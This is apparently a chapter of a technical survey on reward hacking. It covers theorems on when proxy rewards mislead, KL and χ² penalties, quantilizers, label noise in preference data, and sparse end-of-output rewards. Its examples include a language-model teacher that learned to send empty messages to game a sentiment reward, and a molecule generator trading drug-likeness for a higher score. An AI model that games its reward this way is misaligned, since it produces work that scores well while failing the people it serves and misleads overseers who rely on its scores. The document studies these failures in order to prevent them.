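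Their theorem covers the case where omitted qualities can fall much further. It assumes that for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that any sufficiently large change makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Now take any fixed proxy Ũ that rises with the qualities it includes, and any level u, however low. If at least one omitted quality can fall far enough, then

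Ũ(s) → its highest possible value implies that U(s) ends at or below u

The converse also holds, since without compactness some incomplete proxy avoids this result. The theorem does not cover partial optimisation, and it applies only when there is a real trade-off between qualities. Adding facts to a short answer may leave less room for explanation, for example, but correcting a wrong chord in a song need not make anything else worse.

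Optimisation can end in catastrophe even when no quality is left out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* extends this model to an agent that learns to care about all the same qualities as people do, and finds conditions under which this still happens.

### Which proxies can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for higher scores never to mean lower quality. For any model π, let J_r(π) be its average proxy score and J_v(π) its average true value. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable if two models π and π′ exist such that

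J_r(π) < J_r(π′) and J_v(π) > J_v(π′)

In other words, moving from the first model to the second would raise the score and lower the quality.

A proxy can rank every output correctly and still rise while true value falls. Suppose a bad, a fair and a good output have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy scores of 0, 1.5 and 2. A model that writes the good output 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both measures. A model that always writes the fair output averages 1.5 on the proxy but only 1 in true value. The second model scores higher on the proxy because the proxy's gap between bad and fair is too large.

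Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is nearly universal. Their theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions and a reward for each step that depends only on the current state and action. If the set of possible models includes every small adjustment to some model's probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every model the same average score or ranks all the models exactly as the true reward does. For a system that writes one complete output, producing the same ranking requires r(x) = a · v(x) + b, with a greater than zero. Restricting the set to models with nearly the best possible proxy score does not help, because the smaller set also includes small adjustments.

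The situation is better when there are only a few options. Suppose a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms. A reward of one point for each of any two rooms is unhackable, even though it ignores the third. A reward for only one room is hackable, because cleaning the other two would be better but would earn nothing. Small differences in the rooms' importance can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of one point for each is safe. If the last room is worth 3, that reward is unsafe, because the last room is worth more than the other two together.

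This is a very strict standard. Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never make the harmful change. In the example with bad, fair and good outputs, full optimisation would always end with the good output. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect proxy, but it doesn't predict how much damage an imperfect one will do.

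### Very rare outputs with very high scores

A KL penalty makes rare outputs expensive, so it might seem that a strong enough penalty would always limit the harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. They wrote the proxy score U as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would predict. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

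If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is another model with

average score > M and KL divergence < ε

Suppose the reference model produces a score above t with probability 1/t³. Another model could raise that probability to 1/t and keep everything else in proportion. These outputs would then contribute at least 1 point to its average score, whatever the value of t:

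| Outputs scoring above | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 |

The model can gain the same benefit from increasingly rare outputs while the penalty shrinks. Replacing 1/t with 1,000/t would add at least 1,000 points, and the penalty would still shrink towards zero. If the probability of a score above t were instead e^(−t), the penalty would stay at about 1. With heavy tails, the sum Z in the formula for the best model is infinite at every β, so there is no best model.

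If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, these models can reach any average score while their average true value is no higher than the reference model's. This result holds even if the errors depend on quality. It does not show that training would find such a model, and the researchers thought it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Because of this independence, the best model multiplies the probabilities by separate factors for true value and error, so the errors do not interfere with selecting good outputs.

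Independence between error and quality is a demanding condition. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but has large random errors for outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go mostly to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and strong selection cannot raise average quality by more than one standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues used a similar case to show that light-tailed errors that average zero are not enough on their own.

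Researchers tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token strings that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

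Many hand-written rewards have a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, so they cannot be heavy-tailed. They can still be inaccurate. The score in the three-output example never exceeds 8, but training still ruins the model at a low β. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that a link between error and quality also explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found.

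### A proxy that is accurate on ordinary outputs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that Skalse and colleagues' definition rules out nearly every useful proxy. They argued that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with quality for the behaviour they can imagine. Their own definition of reward hacking therefore requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, ρ, on a starting model's behaviour. Under this definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than the starting model's.

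The three-output example meets this definition. The correlation is 0.85 before training, which most designers would find encouraging. Someone who checked 500 outputs would have a 61% chance of never seeing C, in which case they would conclude that the score was perfect.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. For a model that writes one complete output, it is

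true gain / σ_v ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain / σ_r − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

Here σ_v and σ_r are the standard deviations of the true value and the proxy score under the starting model. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the trained model has moved:

χ² = Σ π(x)² / p(x) − 1

The formula assumes that the trained model never writes anything that had zero probability at the start. If the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have improved.

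In the three-output example, χ² is 0.55 when β is 2, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.049; the actual gain is 0.051. When β is 1, χ² is about 123, and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.81; the actual loss is 0.78. KL divergence rises much less, from 0.08 to 1.84, because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more common an output has become. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty based on χ².

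They tested both penalties in several simulators and on a language model, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with the usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
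| Proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

The two penalties gave different results on glucose mainly because they compare different things. The usual penalty compares the probability of each action in a given situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks very similar by that measure, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty in this test also compared how often each situation arose. This distinction doesn't exist for a chatbot that writes a single answer, and the two penalties gave similar results in that case, given the variation between runs.

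These results show that a faulty proxy can still be useful. They are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, and developers usually cannot see the true reward.

Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This guarantee compares the optimised model only with the starting one, so the result could still be far from the best possible.

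### Setting limits instead of weights

Some designers avoid adding everything into one score. They maximise one quality and set limits on the others:

maximise the average of r(x), subject to the average of cᵢ(x) ≤ dᵢ for each limit i

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one quality can make up for any loss in another. The molecule generator in *Sequence Tutor* raised logP while lowering drug-likeness. A required minimum for drug-likeness would have ruled out that trade-off.

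At the optimum, a limit on an average acts like a penalty with a particular weight, but the algorithm finds that weight. This helps when people know what limit they want but not how large the penalty should be. A chemist may know that a molecule should weigh less than 500 daltons without knowing how many points of logP to deduct for each extra dalton.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that limits only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. This objection is fair when the reward omits a quality, since nobody can limit something they haven't thought of. A limit also doesn't reward a model for doing better than required, and a model can satisfy it without achieving the limit's purpose.

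An ideal limit on optimization would keep every quality the proxy omits unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the included qualities correctly. This is hard in practice because the list of omitted qualities is long and partly unknown.

A quantilizer, one of the alternatives that Skalse and colleagues mention, limits the search by drawing at random from the top-scoring share of the reference model's outputs instead of looking for the single best one. If that share is 10%, no output can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. In the three-output example, the quantilizer would then write C 1% of the time and A the rest, for a mean true value of 1.97. With a share of 0.1%, it would write only C.

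### When limited optimisation helps

Imperfect rewards can still be useful despite these results. They have improved melodies, summaries and image generators, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. How much optimisation is useful depends on how common the real improvements are compared with the mistakes.

In the three-output example, improvements are common because 40% of the model's outputs are B and could be A, while the mis-scored output, C, is rare. Picking the highest-scoring of eight outputs gives a mean true value of 1.98, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 gives 0.10. Best-of-eight also beats the best KL setting, which reaches 1.66. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether C scores 8 or 800. A KL-penalised model responds to the size of the scores, so a larger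 scoring error has a larger effect.

Limited optimisation also works when the reward covers the qualities that most need improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this need by how much utility rises for each unit of the limited resource used on a quality. In the content example, revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two qualities start at 7, so a unit used on revenue or engagement at first raises utility seven times as much as a unit used on the others. Rewarding revenue and engagement is the right choice until all four qualities reach 5, when the designers should change the reward or stop.

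Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that rewarding the most valuable qualities guarantees an improvement near the starting point. This holds only if utility and the resource limit change smoothly, with no increasing returns, and the system never wastes resources. If the system can destroy an omitted quality for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Designers can repeat the process with updated rewards if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to respond.

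This requires someone to measure quality often enough to notice when it stops improving. Sudden drops make that difficult, because the trend beforehand may look healthy. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed using a program to compare a new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted one and flag unusual differences.

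## What scarce data, noisy data and missing structure change

Teams often write a reward by hand because their data is poor, but the same data trains the reference model that has to stop the reward from doing harm. In the conclusion of *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues conceded that writing a reward by hand is not an attractive idea, but argued that learning from data instead "is limited by the quality of the data that can be collected". They added that even the best sequence models often failed to learn high-level structure.

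"That approach" almost certainly means learning only from data, because the sentences that follow warn of hidden biases in data and contrast the method with relying on such data alone. Grammatically, the phrase refers to writing a reward by hand, but nobody has to collect data to write a rule such as "stay in key". In the introduction, the researchers are just as wary of hand-written rewards, which they say often "cannot be fully trusted". They are therefore defending a combination of rules that correct the data's faults and data that supplies what the rules leave out.

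The combination works only if the reference model is reliable where the rules are wrong, and poor data makes that less likely.

### A reference model trained on noisy data

In the three-output example, A was good, B was fair, and C was a bad output with a mistakenly high score. The reference model wrote C once in a thousand attempts, and training with β = 2 raised its share to only 2.3%. Now suppose that 5% of the training examples are like C, and the reference model imitates them faithfully:

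| Output | Score | True value | Before reward training | After, with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 57% | 31.6% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 38% | 12.8% |
| C | 8 | −1 | 5% | 55.6% |

Training now lowers the mean true value from 1.47 to 0.20. In the clean version, the same training raised it from 1.60 to 1.65. The scores and β are the same, but the KL penalty for writing C is now much smaller. For a model that writes only C, the penalty is β · ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of C. That is 6.9β when p is 0.001 and 3.0β when p is 0.05.

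A larger β reduces the damage but can't produce a gain. At β = 10, C still rises to 9.1%, and the mean true value is 1.39. The correlation between the score and the true value falls from 0.85 under the clean reference model to −0.51 under the noisy one, so even a slight push towards higher scores now lowers quality. With A and B in this ratio, no value of β improves on the reference model if it writes C more than about 1.4% of the time. The mean true value under best-of-eight sampling also falls, from 1.98 to 0.99.

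A small dataset can pass this point through bad luck, since one faulty tune in a collection of fifty is already 2%.

The defence still holds for faults that the rules cover, such as the repeated notes in the melodies. If C's score were 0 instead of 8, training with β = 2 would cut its share from 5% to 2.2% and raise the mean true value to 1.65. The long carbon chains were the opposite case, since both the score and the training data favoured them. Noisy data is a good reason to write a rule against a known fault, but it also makes mistakes elsewhere in the reward more dangerous.

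### Rare outputs and small datasets

When data is scarce, the reference model's probabilities are least reliable for outputs unlike its training examples. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language in which they could calculate every probability exactly. The language was the output of a network they had trained on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language.

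The new models gave too little probability to sentences they had not seen, especially rarer ones. More training data reduced this shortfall but did not remove it. The models also tended to give too much probability to sentences that the researchers had garbled. The models were small by present standards, so the errors may be a different size today.

Such errors can make a KL penalty discourage good new ideas. Suppose the reference model gives an unusual but good melody a tenth of the probability it should have, and a garbled melody ten times what it should have. The odds between them are then wrong by a factor of 100, and the good melody needs an extra 4.6β points of score to make up for it.

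Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied the problem in a small language model. They first taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight. A few tokens, where the model had to handle the extra digit, decided whether the answer was right, and the reference model was unusually uncertain about them. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the trained model often slipped back to its old probabilities on these tokens. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty on each token by

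(1 − H / H_max)^k

where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. H_max is the entropy when every token is equally likely, and k controls how quickly the penalty falls as uncertainty rises. If the reference model is torn evenly between two of 20 possible characters, the penalty falls to 77% of its usual size with k = 1 and to 7% with k = 10. The model trained this way did significantly better.

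This adjustment can't help if the reference model is confidently wrong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that a reference policy with too little uncertainty can slow or prevent learning, even if its average action is fairly good.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found the opposite danger. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take, so it gives those actions some probability, which reward training can increase. In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. They capped the KL divergence for the whole conversation at 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms).

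The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 judged the original model better in 89% of comparisons. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the original model in 85% of comparisons.

A cap of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer a friendly student with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the model stayed close to its reference model but moved much further from the people the reference model imitates.

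They also proved a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. Once something simple but unprecedented happens, some policy can score almost perfectly while staying within a KL limit that does not grow with the amount of training data. No real model works this way, so the theorem is better as a warning than as a prediction. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that uses the lowest probability given by any plausible model and asks a person for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently.

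Vassoyan and colleagues relax the penalty in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues found it too weak. They can both be right because their rewards differ. Exploration does no harm when a program checks sums and accepts only the correct total, but it can lead a model to exploit a sentiment score that gives partial credit for silence. Relaxing the penalty in unfamiliar situations makes sense only when the reward is reliable there, and a team with little data has few examples on which to test that.

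### How often people agree

Learning a reward from human comparisons doesn't avoid the problem, because people often disagree. Labellers agreed with researchers only 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chat answers, versus 77% on the Reddit summaries. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and they matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

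Language models are cheaper than human labellers but not obviously better. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used a language model to relabel 155,577 human comparisons, and its labels matched the human ones 68% of the time.

Wu also tested how firmly people held their preferences. In 200 trials, participants chose an answer, and on the next page Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why it was better. They failed to object 91% of the time, and some praised details of the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but it does not show that the original labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

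Mistakes in processing labels can also go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by manual inspection, months after the release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### What label noise does to a reward model

Random labeling mistakes do less harm than these figures suggest. Suppose people prefer one answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, the preference appears to be 65% and the gap shrinks to 0.63, but the better answer still scores higher. Under a KL penalty, shrinking every gap to about a third works much like tripling β, so the main effect is that the trained model stays closer to the reference model.

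In Wu's experiments with HH-RLHF, reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the accuracy of a reward model with 86 million parameters by less than one percentage point, which a developer could easily miss. With 30% reversed, the model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was more sensitive to label errors, and halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%.

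*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The average score fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the training labels were random, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were.

Real labelling mistakes are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. To test the effect of such errors, Wu reversed the preference labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward model's signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact.

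A reward model that has learned nothing about quality can still tend to score longer answers higher. When Wu reversed half the labels, leaving no information in them, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. Using this model to choose the best of up to 64 answers gave no improvement, as measured by the model trained on clean labels, although the scores from the model trained on reversed labels rose steadily with the number of answers.

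### Getting more from few comparisons

Collecting more comparisons can average out random errors. The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts the same slow improvement with noisy labels as with clean ones, but only for larger datasets.

A cheaper option is to create synthetic comparisons. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, did this without writing any new text. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

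1. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers.
2. A small network learns to compress the list to 16 numbers and expand it again.
3. The program adds a little random noise to the compressed version and expands the result, which gives a slightly different "answer".
4. It pairs the variants of preferred answers with the variants of rejected ones and trains the reward model on all the pairs.

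They tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 16 answers, which another reward model then scored:

| Training data | Chat answers (HH-RLHF) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real comparisons | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Eight times as many, using newly written text (best version) | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Eight times as many, using LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS also generated its data in 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. However, the main evidence comes from a reward model rather than people. Expanding 100 comparisons fourfold with synthetic pairs raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, but 1,000 real comparisons gave 1.43. LENS helps when data is scarce, but it doesn't correct noisy labels. Each variant takes its label from a real answer, so a wrong label carries over to every pair generated from it.

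Hand-written features can also assist a learned reward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models on HH-RLHF. All scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 with the addition of four features: an answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. These features help predict which answer people chose, but they don't make the reward safer to optimise, since a model can easily exploit length.

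The argument from scarce data is especially strong in chemistry, where each label may require a laboratory experiment. *PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to improve a given molecule, using between 88 and 662 pairs of similar molecules for each task. On two tasks, the model competed with or beat much larger models. On a third, activity against HIV, it did about as well as or worse than a program that applied known chemical edits without learning. That program succeeded 40% of the time.

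Reinforcement learning against a property predictor raised the HIV figure to 82.6%. A different predictor measured success, but it was trained on the same small dataset and might share some of the first predictor's errors. Lawrence and colleagues also saw reward hacking when they set only a weak requirement that new molecules resemble the original. They note that domain knowledge "reappears in how the optimization problem is defined", since people still choose the similarity measure, the pairs and the reward. This supports the defence in *Sequence Tutor*, although the chemists' knowledge here mostly limits the search rather than scoring the result.

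### Rules for a few notes and rules for a whole work

A rule about a few notes is easy to write because it needs little context and usually has one clear answer. To enforce "no pitch more than four times in a row", a program only has to look at five consecutive notes at a time. Form is harder because it depends on how distant passages relate to each other, and many different forms are good. A 32-bar tune contains 496 pairs of bars, and a programmer would have to decide which pairs should match, how closely, and where contrast would be better.

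This is partly why repeated motifs still accounted for only about one note in 900 after Q-learning in the melody experiment. Rules for musical form become practical to write when a genre fixes the form in advance, as the Galician *xota* does.

### One score for many decisions

A program can usually judge a work as a whole only when it is complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup for language models: the KL penalty applies to every token, but the reward model's score is given only at the end.

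Suppose a story has ten scenes, each good 80% of the time, and earns a reward only if all ten are good. About 11% of stories succeed. A scene in a failed story is bad 22% of the time, compared with 20% for scenes overall. The average failed story contains nearly eight good scenes, and training makes them less likely along with the bad ones. Good scenes still become more likely on balance because they also appear in every successful story, but this takes many stories to show. Scoring each scene separately would be much more efficient, but a grader that reads one scene at a time can't detect contradictions with earlier scenes.

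The KL penalty also falls unevenly across an output. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) compares a stretch of reasoning, typically 100 to 500 tokens, with the single token by which a model decides to stop or try again. If each token changes by a similar amount, the penalty on the reasoning is roughly a hundred times larger than the penalty on the decision. The penalty therefore does little to restrain the decision, even though that one token changes the rest of the output.

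Cohen and colleagues saw the same thing in their silent teacher, which used most of its allowed KL on the first few replies and could then stay silent while adding almost none. When they made the conversations longer without raising the cap, silence was about as frequent as before with a cap of 10 nats and more frequent with a cap of 20.

### What larger models have changed

As evidence of missing structure, Jaques and colleagues cited Graves's 2013 network and WaveNet, from 2016. That evidence is out of date for text, because GPT-5 can write long stories with very few detected contradictions. The model that searched for those contradictions could read a whole story at once, so a long context also makes it possible to grade some global qualities without writing a rule for them, although consistency is easier to grade than form.

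Large models have also made a single score at the end of an attempt more useful. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to write long solutions from little more than a check of the final answer. Its base model could already solve some of the problems, and a program could check a vast number of attempts with little computation, but no such program exists for novels or symphonies.

Better initial training does not always make reinforcement learning more effective. In the addition experiments, models first trained on longer numbers started with higher accuracy but tended to stop improving during reinforcement learning. Vassoyan and colleagues suggest that these models made too few early mistakes to explore much, and that their remaining errors followed less of a pattern. A larger general model also does not provide new laboratory measurements or more recordings of a rare folk dance, so hand-written knowledge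 is still useful where such data is scarce.

### Comparing the types of reward

The table covers only the data for the reward. The generator also needs training data, and all five types depend on it to some extent.

| Reward | Data it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | None to write the rules, but sample outputs to tune their weights | High scores for bad outputs that the rules do not cover, such as long carbon chains |
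| Answer checkers and tests | Problems with known answers, or a set of tests for each program | Rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, or passing programs that fail outside the tests |
| Rewards learned from example works | From a few hundred good examples to tens of thousands | Matching the general style of the collection while missing specifics, such as the number of objects in a picture |
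| Rewards learned from preferences | Usually tens of thousands of comparisons or more | Favouring long or flattering answers, especially when labels are noisy |
| Rubrics | Criteria for each type of task or each question, often based on a reference answer, and a capable grader | Rewarding answers that include more points even when they also contain more errors |
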